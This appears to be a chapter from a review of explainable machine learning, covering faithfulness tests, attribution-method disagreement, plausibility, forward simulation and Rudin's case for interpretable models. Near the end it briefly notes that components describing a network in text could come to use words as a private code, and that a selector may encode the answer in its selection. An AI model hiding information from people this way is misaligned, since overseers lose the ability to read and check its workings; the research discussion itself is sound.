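### When researchers test the tests

Chan and colleagues found that two faithfulness tests disagreed about explanations of a single prediction. A network had classified the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive, and four methods scored its words. LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on a test that measures what share of the words must be removed, most important first, before the decision changes. The explanation from a method that scores each word by deleting it ranked first on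 sufficiency and last on the other test.

Chan and colleagues checked which tests to trust by pairing real attributions with random scores and counting how often each test rated the real one higher. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two types of network. Comprehensiveness did best, at about 77% for the language model BERT, and sufficiency reached 74%. The worst test scored 8%. It checks only whether deleting the single top word flips the decision, which rarely happens, so most pairs tied and were counted as failures.

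These percentages depend on the assumption that a real attribution is more faithful than random numbers, which is reasonable on average but not in every case. In roughly a quarter of the pairs, the random scores did at least as well on comprehensiveness as the real attribution, and either the test or the attribution could be at fault.

Tomsett and colleagues studied consistency on a larger scale, with 10,000 small photographs, one network, four attribution methods and an edge detector for comparison. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input did best if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were replaced with a random colour. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed, with edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last.

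An edge detector does not use the network, so its success reveals a flaw in the test. The detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with an average colour removes little information. Painting over the pixels along an edge changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible.

The rankings of methods were also inconsistent from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image yields the same ranking and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The results come from a single network and dataset, so Tomsett and colleagues present them as a demonstration of what can go wrong.

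In newer work on language models, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit the facts stored in a model so that they can tell in advance which of two written explanations is faithful. This avoids the need to treat random scores as the unfaithful side. For example, one model is edited to give Berlin as the capital of France, and another to give London. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each model's explanation is unfaithful to the other model. A useful test should score a model's own explanation higher than the other model's.

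Zaman and Srivastava applied seven such tests to two language models on four tasks. None beat a baseline of 0.50 for every model and task. The most reliable test, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, was significantly better than the baseline in five of eight measurements. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation in 82% of fact-checking cases for one model and 28% for the other. Using larger models did not consistently improve the results.

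Two features of the design make the results look somewhat worse than they are. Several tests give only a yes or no, so they often score both explanations alike, and a tie counts as a failure, which is how one test could score exactly 0. On one task, a check of the edits suggested that they had often not worked, so the answers treated as correct there are doubtful. Even so, the tests with graded scores gave mixed results on the other tasks, and no test significantly beat the baseline on the task that needs several steps of reasoning.

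Researchers in 2026 have mostly stopped looking for one authoritative score. Sarpong and Commey recommend running several different tests and reporting where the results disagree, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* concludes that no single measure suffices for all tasks. This advice is sound, but when scores conflict, the choice of explanation still depends on the intended use, as Shanklin and colleagues argue.

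### Why attribution methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a follow-up study, participants compared pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either relied on arbitrary rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

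Krishna and colleagues also measured how much explanation methods disagree. For a network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

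Such disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. SHAP's explanation of the fault detector's decision, again counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, depends on the replacement value. With a replacement value of 3, the detector flags the series only if the third and fourth readings are both present, so each receives 1/2 and the others receive nothing, which is explanation A. With a replacement value of 0 or 1, any one of the last three readings is enough to cause a flag, so each of them receives 1/3, which is explanation B. Both results follow correctly from SHAP's formula, but one compares the readings with a series held at 3 and the other with a series held at 0 or 1.

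Trouble starts when a reader draws a conclusion that the scores do not support. With a replacement value of 1, SHAP gives the third reading a score of zero, yet raising that reading from 1 to 2 clears the flag. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data $\mu$:

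$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

It is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose someone wants to infer from a feature's score whether raising the feature slightly will raise or lower the output. The reference data usually include inputs far from the one in question. A model can therefore behave in any way nearby and still be adjusted far away until the feature gets whatever score one likes. Two models can have identical scores while one output rises and the other falls. For any rule that reads only the scores, Bilodeau and colleagues show that

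$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for each kind of model. A coin flip already achieves equality.

The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and it concerns the worst case. Explanation methods might do better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment, whether the task was to choose the direction of a change or to detect whether a feature mattered. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

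They propose deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For instance, to find out whether ten watermark pixels affect an X-ray classifier, one can vary those pixels and watch the output. If the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The result applies only to the pixels tested.

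*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If two features carry much the same information, one training run may rely more on the first and the next run more on the second. A faithful ranking must then change between runs, unless it declares the two features tied. Keeping one feature ahead of the other in every run would misrepresent one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

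They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced the share of flipped rankings to below 1% but produced ties between interchangeable features. The average describes what models trained on such data tend to use. But a refused loan applicant faces one particular model, and a ranking that changes with retraining may describe that model more faithfully than the average does.

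### What a high score licenses

A high score on a perturbation test supports the claim that replacing particular parts of an input with a particular value lowers the model's score for a class by a certain amount. An operator can use B's success on deletion to decide which readings to reset, but not to conclude that the detector responds to high readings. That conclusion would require a test that separates the effect of high readings from the effect of changes in readings.

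Passing both the deletion test and the keep-only test supports a stronger claim, provided that the explanation is selective. Marking all six readings passes both tests with every replacement value in the table but explains nothing. A score should therefore be reported with the number of marked parts, the score of a random ranking and, for images, the score of an edge detector. If the edge detector scores as well as the heatmap, the heatmap's score is no evidence that it depends on the model.

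A faithfulness score averaged over many inputs can justify choosing one method over another for similar work, if the methods rank the same when removed pixels are replaced with a different value. But the average can't show that a single heatmap is faithful when the best method varies from image to image, as Tomsett and colleagues found. Someone who must act on one decision can test it directly by changing the input in the way they care about and running the model again.

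## What it means for an explanation to be interpretable to people

Human interpretability depends on a reader, whereas researchers can compute most faithfulness scores without showing the explanation to anyone. The term covers readability, plausibility and understanding, each of which has its own measures, but authors often don't make clear which they mean. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some papers use "human-interpretability" for readability alone and "persuasiveness" for plausibility.

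### Readability

The easiest way to measure readability is to count an explanation's parts, such as highlighted words, lines in a list of rules, or non-zero weights in a linear model. Researchers call an explanation with few parts sparse. Counting needs no participants, but the counts are hard to compare across formats. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask how a model that is sparse in features compares with one that is sparse in prototypes, since one prototype can hold much more information than one feature. They treat the cognitive chunk, a piece of information that a person handles as a whole, as the basic unit of an explanation. For example, a doctor may read "neurological disorder" as one chunk, while a lay reader needs the list of diseases.

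Reading time is a more direct measure of interpretability. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number and length of the lines, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms. They recorded how long people took to answer questions using the rules, how often the answers were right, and how easy people found the rules to use. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand instead of deriving them from a trained model, so faithfulness could not affect the results.

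A shorter explanation can take people longer to use. Naming a recurring condition can shorten an explanation, because later lines can use the name instead of repeating the condition. But in an experiment reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people took longer when the rules named such conditions than when the rules spelled them out. Longer explanations also slowed people down and received lower ratings, but had little effect on how accurately people answered.

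### Plausibility

To measure plausibility, researchers can ask people to rate how convincing explanations are or to choose the better of two, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call binary forced choice. More often, they ask annotators to mark the parts of an input that justify the answer, and then compute how far these parts, $H$, overlap with the parts $M$ that the explanation marks. A common measure is intersection over union:

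$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

Suppose an engineer marks the three high readings in the fault detector's series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. Explanation B marks the same three and scores 1. Explanation A marks the third and fourth readings, only one of which the engineer marked, and scores 1/4. If the reference is instead the pair of readings the detector compared, the scores swap, so A gets 1 and B gets 1/4. The same formula thus measures plausibility or faithfulness, depending on where the reference came from.

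*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Plausibility was the most common criterion among the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 of which measured it. However, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), which calls the property "persuasibility", warns that human annotations measure even plausibility poorly for complicated tasks, because different groups of users may mark different things.

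### Understanding

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Speith, Crook and colleagues propose defining understanding in terms of human abilities. Researchers would then test understanding by having people predict the model's decisions, state its rule or spot its errors, for example.

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, is the usual test, but it is easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identify several ways in which people can score well without learning anything from the explanations:

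- An explanation shown with the test input may give away the answer, as LIME's does when it includes the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explain some inputs and test people on others.
- People may learn from the example decisions alone, so the test needs a baseline without explanations.
- People may simply guess the true label, which is usually also the model's output. The test should therefore balance inputs that the model gets right with inputs that it gets wrong.

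They also require an answer for every input, because an explanation that covers only a few cases could otherwise look better than it is. Participants first study 16 examples with the model's decisions and predict its decisions on new inputs. They then see the same 16 examples with explanations and predict again, and the change in accuracy measures the effect of the explanations. Balancing the inputs is especially important because, as *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out, a model is easier to simulate when its predictions match what people already expect.

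In a counterfactual simulation test, people learn the model's output for an input, then predict its output for a changed version of that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking people which change would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal ask for a prediction instead because predictions are easier to collect at scale.

A person can predict most of a classifier's decisions without knowing its rule. Suppose someone has studied explanation B and believes that the fault detector flags any reading above 4. In a test of ten series, eight start at 1 and either stay there or jump to 5, so the mistaken belief gives the right answer every time. The other two stay at 5, and the person wrongly expects a flag. They score 80%, but asking them to state the rule would reveal the mistake. Baer and colleagues tested both abilities and found that, of the 23 people who correctly predicted at least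 80% of decisions from fully correct explanations, only 12 could also name the pattern behind those decisions. Some of the others may have known the pattern but lacked the words for it.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* objects more generally that being able to replicate a process does not imply understanding it. It cites John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook. Someone could likewise work through the fault detector's program by hand and never notice that it looks for jumps.

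Spotting errors also requires knowledge of the task. Even an operator who can state the detector's rule perfectly will accept a false alarm after a sensor recalibration if they don't know about the recalibration.

Trust is a willingness to rely on the model. People can trust a model they can't predict, and being able to predict a model well can lead them to distrust it. Satisfaction is an opinion about the explanation. Despite its name, Lage and colleagues' "subjective satisfaction" score recorded how easy people found an explanation to use, which is closer to readability. Questionnaires that ask people whether they understand the model measure only whether they think they do.

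### Explanations with one property and not another

"The second reading was 1" is about as short as an explanation of the fault detector's flag can be, but it gives a false account of the decision and would convince nobody.

People can find an explanation convincing and still be unable to predict the model's answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was also hard to find, but it said it was not. More generally, Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between how plausible people considered an explanation and how accurately it let them predict the model's answers.

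An implausible explanation can also help people understand a classifier. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a classifier that separates bees from flies and a heatmap that highlights a flower in a picture of a bee. The heatmap is implausible because a flower is not part of a bee, and on its own it doesn't tell the viewer what the classifier found there. A caption that names the flower lets the viewer see how the classifier reached its answer, even though the reason is a bad one.

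### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers check whether the explanations improve the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing this improvement with the improvement from explanations written by other people. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, and that evidence is the most expensive to collect.

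Human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it enough for lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects and instead measures a proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. They argue that at all three levels the evaluation should match the claim, so researchers who claim that an explanation helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

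Two evaluations at the same level can measure different properties. Binary forced choice and forward simulation are both human-grounded, but forced choice usually measures plausibility, while forward simulation measures understanding. If a paper reports only "a user study", readers can't tell whether the participants could use the explanation.

### A useful heatmap that misdescribes the model

Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example to show that even users' success on a task can mislead. A text classifier comes with a heatmap that highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the correct decisions and doubt the others.

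Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets 80 out of 100 right. Its heatmaps highlight words when the decision is correct and punctuation when it is wrong. A user who accepts every decision gets 80 right, while a user who reverses the decisions with highlighted punctuation gets all 100 right. The heatmap shows this user whether each decision is correct, which a green or red light could do just as well. But the highlighted words played no special part in any decision, so a user who took them for the classifier's reasons would be wrong about all of them.

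Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but they argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

A heatmap that highlights words when the classifier is right and punctuation when it is wrong would pass a badly designed forward simulation test. A participant who can tell whether a review is favourable could predict the classifier's output every time by choosing the true label when words are highlighted and the opposite label when punctuation is. Withholding explanations from the test inputs, as Hase and Bansal do, would prevent this because the participant could no longer tell which reviews the classifier gets wrong. Balancing the inputs by whether the classifier is correct would not prevent it.

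### Where forward simulation belongs

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output and are scored on whether they match it, so it can count as a test of either interpretability or faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among existing tests of faithfulness, even though they reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. These positions are compatible if "performance" means getting the task right, because participants in a simulation test must match the model's output even when it is wrong.

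Two papers from 2026 give nearly the same test different names. Mayne and colleagues, who used language models as the predictors, measure faithfulness by how much an explanation improves the accuracy of predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, treat such an improvement as a measure of usefulness, and ask whether explanations can help people predict a model even if they are not strictly faithful. Their participants saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one.

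Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person. They point out that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful, since they reproduce every output, but people can hardly predict anything from them. When people fail a simulation test, then, the explanation may be false, or it may be true but unreadable. If they pass, the explanation gave them some information about the model's outputs in a form they could use, provided that the test ruled out other ways to score well.

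The size of the gain also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth repeated their test with two language models in place of people. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, largely because the stronger model already predicted well without them. Both models received the same explanations, so faithfulness cannot account for the difference.

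When language models replace people in tests of explanations, it is harder to ensure that they predict a classifier's outputs by learning how it works. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of the task and the names of the classes. On several datasets, the language models still predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, so they had evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", the highest-scoring explanation merely revealed which class each label stood for, for example "surgeon", and contained nothing about how the classifier recognised surgeons.

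### Which disagreements remain

Some disputes disappear once the properties have separate names. Two researchers can disagree about whether explanation B is interpretable and both be right, because B is easy to read and looks convincing but leads people to mispredict the detector. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgment also conflicts less with user studies than it first appears, because they exclude ratings, human annotations and task performance as evidence of faithfulness but accept that task performance is important for evaluating an explanation's usefulness.

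Other disputes are about what explanations are for, and better terms do not resolve them. No readability score, for instance, can determine how much an explanation of a large network may leave out. Researchers can agree on every fact about the heatmap of words and punctuation and still disagree about whether to use it. A user who only wants to sort film reviews correctly has no reason to object to it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. There the explanation carries legal weight, and a judge who relied on such a heatmap would be citing random words as the model's reasons.

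## The argument for putting faithfulness first

In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge relies on an explanation of that prediction, assuming the explanation describes how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here. An implausible one might at least make the judge hesitate.

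The example contains a general argument:

1. To explain a decision is to make a claim about the model.
2. A false claim misleads anyone who relies on it.
3. People cannot tell from an explanation whether the claim is true.
4. Researchers must therefore test explanations for faithfulness without asking people how good the explanations are.

### What a false explanation does

COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate it. The linear model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the accusation does not follow from the linear model. COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history in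 the data. A linear model could therefore use race to make up for a curve it cannot fit, even if COMPAS never uses race.

A defendant who believed ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS scores would contest the use of race, when the real problem might be a typing error. Each COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 entries, and Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries were wrong, more than half of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. ProPublica's model may still have described a real pattern in the scores, but Rudin would call it a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

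Unfaithful explanations can mislead developers too. In their follow-up paper, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlighted words help a developer decide whether a model used the wrong part of a text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. These errors need different repairs, so a developer who trusts a false highlight may choose the wrong one.

False explanations can also mislead people about whether to trust a model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair bail model by using explanations that concealed its unfairness. Camburu adds in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that an unfaithful explanation can turn people against a reliable model.

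But a false explanation does little harm if somebody checks it before acting on it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drug discovery, where an attribution may suggest which part of a genetic sequence to study. A laboratory experiment then tests the suggestion, so a false attribution wastes an experiment. The judge can't test an explanation this way, so the argument for putting faithfulness first is much stronger in court than in the laboratory.

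### Why a convincing explanation can hide a flaw

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because, if people understood the model, they would not need the explanation. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) adds that a truthful explanation may look wrong because the model's reasoning may seem wrong to people. People cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

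An experiment by Wang and Wang shows how easily a viewer could blame an explanation method for a fault in the model. They took an untrained image network that classified only about 0.1% of photographs correctly, then altered each photograph imperceptibly to raise the network's score for the correct class. Its accuracy rose to 99.96%, compared with 72.23% for a trained network on the original photographs. The trained network's heatmaps neatly covered the objects, but the untrained network's did not. The untrained network had never learned what the objects looked like, so tidy heatmaps would have been more suspicious than untidy ones. But a viewer who saw only its correct answers and untidy heatmaps would probably conclude that the explanation method had failed.

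A merely plausible explanation is most dangerous when the model has a flaw. Rudin cites a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. The table compares such a network with a sound one that uses the lungs. A merely plausible explanation marks whatever a doctor would expect, whichever network it explains.

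| | Faithful explanation | Merely plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, which uses the lungs | Marks the lungs. The doctor trusts the model with good reason. | Marks the lungs. The doctor trusts the model and happens to be right. |
| Flawed model, which uses the word "portable" | Marks the word. The doctor discovers the flaw. | Marks the lungs. The doctor trusts the model and is mistaken. |

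The merely plausible explanation is the same for both models, so the doctor can't tell from it which one is in use. The faithful explanation changes when the model is flawed, which is when the doctor most needs to know. Wang and Wang make a similar comparison and argue that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, because they may reveal that the model works in an implausible way.

### Rules for evaluators

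Jacovi and Goldberg turn the argument into rules for anyone who tests faithfulness:

- Do not ask people to rate the explanations, because ratings measure plausibility.
- Do not compare explanations with labels or reasons that people have supplied. An explanation must also account for the model's wrong predictions, and annotators mark what the model should have used.
- Do not treat better performance by users as evidence, since even the heatmap of random words and punctuation marks would improve it.

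They also ask researchers to state which property they are testing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) expresses the common idea behind such rules, that an explanation must be tested against something it cannot influence. Better writing can raise a reader's rating of an explanation, but it cannot affect how the model's output changes when a researcher alters the input.

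The ban on human judgment is too broad if it covers people who know how the model works from a source other than the explanation, such as the programmer who wrote the fault detector or researchers who have verified that a classifier relies on a cue they planted. They judge an explanation by what they know about the model rather than by how convincing it looks.

Agreement with experts can also be weak evidence of faithfulness if there are independent reasons to think the model is sound. Suppose researchers are 90% sure that a classifier of brain scans uses the tumour. A faithful heatmap then has a 90% chance of marking the tumour. If an unfaithful heatmap would mark it 30% of the time, a marked tumour favours faithfulness by 3 to 1. If the researchers are only 50% sure that the classifier uses the tumour, the ratio falls to 5 to 3. And if the explanation method learned to imitate doctors'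 annotations, an unfaithful heatmap would mark the tumour almost every time, so agreement would be almost no evidence of faithfulness.

High accuracy alone does not provide those independent grounds. A network that relies on the word "portable" can be accurate in a hospital where the portable machine goes to the sickest patients but fail when the hospital changes its equipment.

### Does aiming for plausibility achieve its purpose?

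Researchers who optimise explanations for plausibility usually want to make models easier to understand, more transparent and more trustworthy. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that plausibility is a poor guide to all three aims and sometimes does harm. It concedes that a plausible heatmap can help people follow a decision. But other forms of explanation can too, such as a caption naming an unexpected feature, and a plausibility score would penalise them.

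The objection about transparency is that a plausibility score cannot measure how well an explanation describes a model. The score compares the explanation with what people expect, so it would not change if the same explanation were given for a different model.

The harm comes from convincing explanations of wrong decisions, which the paper calls misleading explanations. The paper reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours in 25 brain scans, first alone and then with a model's grade and heatmap. They also rated how closely each heatmap matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 when their final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it did not. This suggests that plausible heatmaps made surgeons more willing to accept the model's grade. However, some surgeons had reached the model's grade on their own, and they may have rated the heatmap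 higher because the model agreed with them.

The paper also compared 16 attribution methods on brain scans. Methods whose heatmaps were more plausible on average also produced more misleading explanations. This is almost inevitable, since a method that makes all its heatmaps more convincing also makes those that accompany wrong predictions more convincing. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pattern would hold among equally faithful ones.

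A theorem in the paper concerns what a person and a model can achieve together. Suppose the person either accepts the model's decision or makes an independent one, and accepts a share $a$ of the decisions whether they are right or wrong. Their joint accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{team}} = a\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{model}} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{person}}$$

If a person is equally likely to accept a model's decisions whether they are right or wrong, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the model's and the person's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. For example, if the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, the person alone is right 70% of the time, and the person accepts 90% of the model's decisions, the team gets 79 right. The team can do better than either if explanations help the person reject the model's mistakes. Suppose the person accepts 72 of the 80 correct decisions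 but only 8 of the 20 wrong ones. At 70% accuracy, the person gets 14 of the remaining 20 cases right, for a total of 86.

So plausibility helps the team only if it tracks whether the model is right. A heatmap that highlights words for correct decisions and punctuation for wrong ones would meet this condition perfectly, and the theorem does not require it to be faithful. The theorem is therefore a reason not to pursue plausibility for its own sake, but it does not support faithfulness. The paper treats faithfulness as a separate minimum requirement. It would keep plausibility to help people check decisions, although plausibility had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the quality of the model's decisions for the 16 methods.

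### A perfect copy explains nothing

The full chain of functions a deep network applies to an input is a perfectly faithful explanation but, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* points out, it would be useless to a human. An explanation in words can fail in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses systems in which one component describes a network's internal activity in text and another reconstructs the activity from that text. The two components could come to use words as a private code, which would allow accurate reconstruction but leave the description unintelligible to people.

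A readable, accurate explanation can still omit what matters. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining the score for "Siberian husky" and the other the score for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look almost the same. They show which part of the image the network uses, but not how the network uses it.

Defenders of faithfulness can accept all of this, because they need to show only that faithfulness is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Researchers would first discard the unfaithful explanations, then choose among the rest for readability and usefulness. The order matters because people's preference for an explanation does not make it truer.

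But strict faithfulness may be impossible, and this procedure would then discard every explanation. Rudin holds that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", since one that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

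An explanation that is sometimes unfaithful can still be useful if users know where the errors occur. If it fails only on inputs from one faulty sensor, users can still rely on it for the others, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by region of the input space. Somebody must then decide how much error is acceptable, and a judge and a film-review website would reasonably choose different limits. Human needs therefore help set the standard, but they are not evidence that an explanation meets it.

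Wang and Wang note that nobody can yet determine directly whether an explanation of a deep network is faithful, so they advise researchers not to claim that it is. The rules are still of some use, because tests such as scrambling the network's weights can expose unfaithful explanations even when they cannot prove that an explanation is faithful.

### Models simple enough to be their own explanation

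Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from the same premises. If explanations of black boxes are unreliable, people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation. The leading example is a model that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
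- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County. A judge can also see that it leaves out factors such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves that out too, but many judges may not know this.

CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

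where $n$ is the number of training examples and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. LIME's formula also penalises complexity, but in a stand-in for the model. CORELS penalises it in the model itself, which removes the gap between the model and the explanation.

Many researchers expect simpler models to be less accurate. Rudin replies that the loss is often negligible for structured data with meaningful features, because a limited amount of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a simple model. Simplicity can even improve accuracy by helping people spot mistakes in the data. When Rudin and colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms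 differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and companies may find it harder to profit from a model that anyone can copy. Rudin considers these drawbacks acceptable where mistakes have serious consequences.

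The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems are too complex for interpretable models. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's first rule is compatible with this argument, because it applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well. The two sides disagree about how often that happens, and the weaker rule would at least produce evidence on that question.

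### Testing the claim of inherent interpretability

Jacovi and Goldberg want claims of inherent interpretability tested, and attention illustrates why. Attention is a mechanism that gives each part of a text a weight when a network combines them. A large weight on one position need not mean that the word there was important, although the weights once seemed to show which words mattered. As Madsen and colleagues explain, an earlier component in many of these networks has already mixed information from different words before the weights apply. Networks built from named modules raise a similar doubt, because each module is itself a black box and one called "filter" is not guaranteed to filter.

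Small rule-based models escape this objection, but they can still test more features than a prediction requires. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) examine a decision tree for noughts and crosses. For one position, the path through the tree tests five features, although two of them guarantee the prediction whatever the values of the other three. They also cite a proof that a path can test any number of features when one would be enough.

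A reader can also cite an irrelevant reason for a prediction made by the Florida rules. For a woman of 30 with one prior offence, a reader might cite her age, her sex and her record as the reasons for predicting no arrest. But her sex rules out the first condition and her single offence rules out the other two, so the prediction would be the same at any age.

This redundancy does not make the tree or the rules unfaithful, since the computation may really have tested every feature on the path. But someone who reads the whole model correctly may still give a longer reason than necessary. Working out what would change a prediction can be even harder. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that, for ordered lists of rules in general, even deciding whether any change would alter it is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They still see a case for preferring such models,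 because software can usually find the shorter reasons efficiently and guarantee that they are correct.

### Training models so that explanations can be tested

Madsen and colleagues think neither building interpretable models nor explaining finished networks has succeeded. Companies often lack the expertise to build interpretable models that can compete with ready-made networks. Researchers who explain finished networks keep proposing methods that others then debunk. Madsen and colleagues therefore propose training general-purpose models with explanation in mind, without forcing them into a simple form.

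One approach is to train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. For instance, a selector removes the features it scores as unnecessary, and the model learns to decide from the rest. But the selector may learn to encode the answer in its selection, as the text classifiers in Jacovi and Goldberg's experiment could have done through the position of their highlights. Training the selector and the model separately can prevent this, but the explanations may still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

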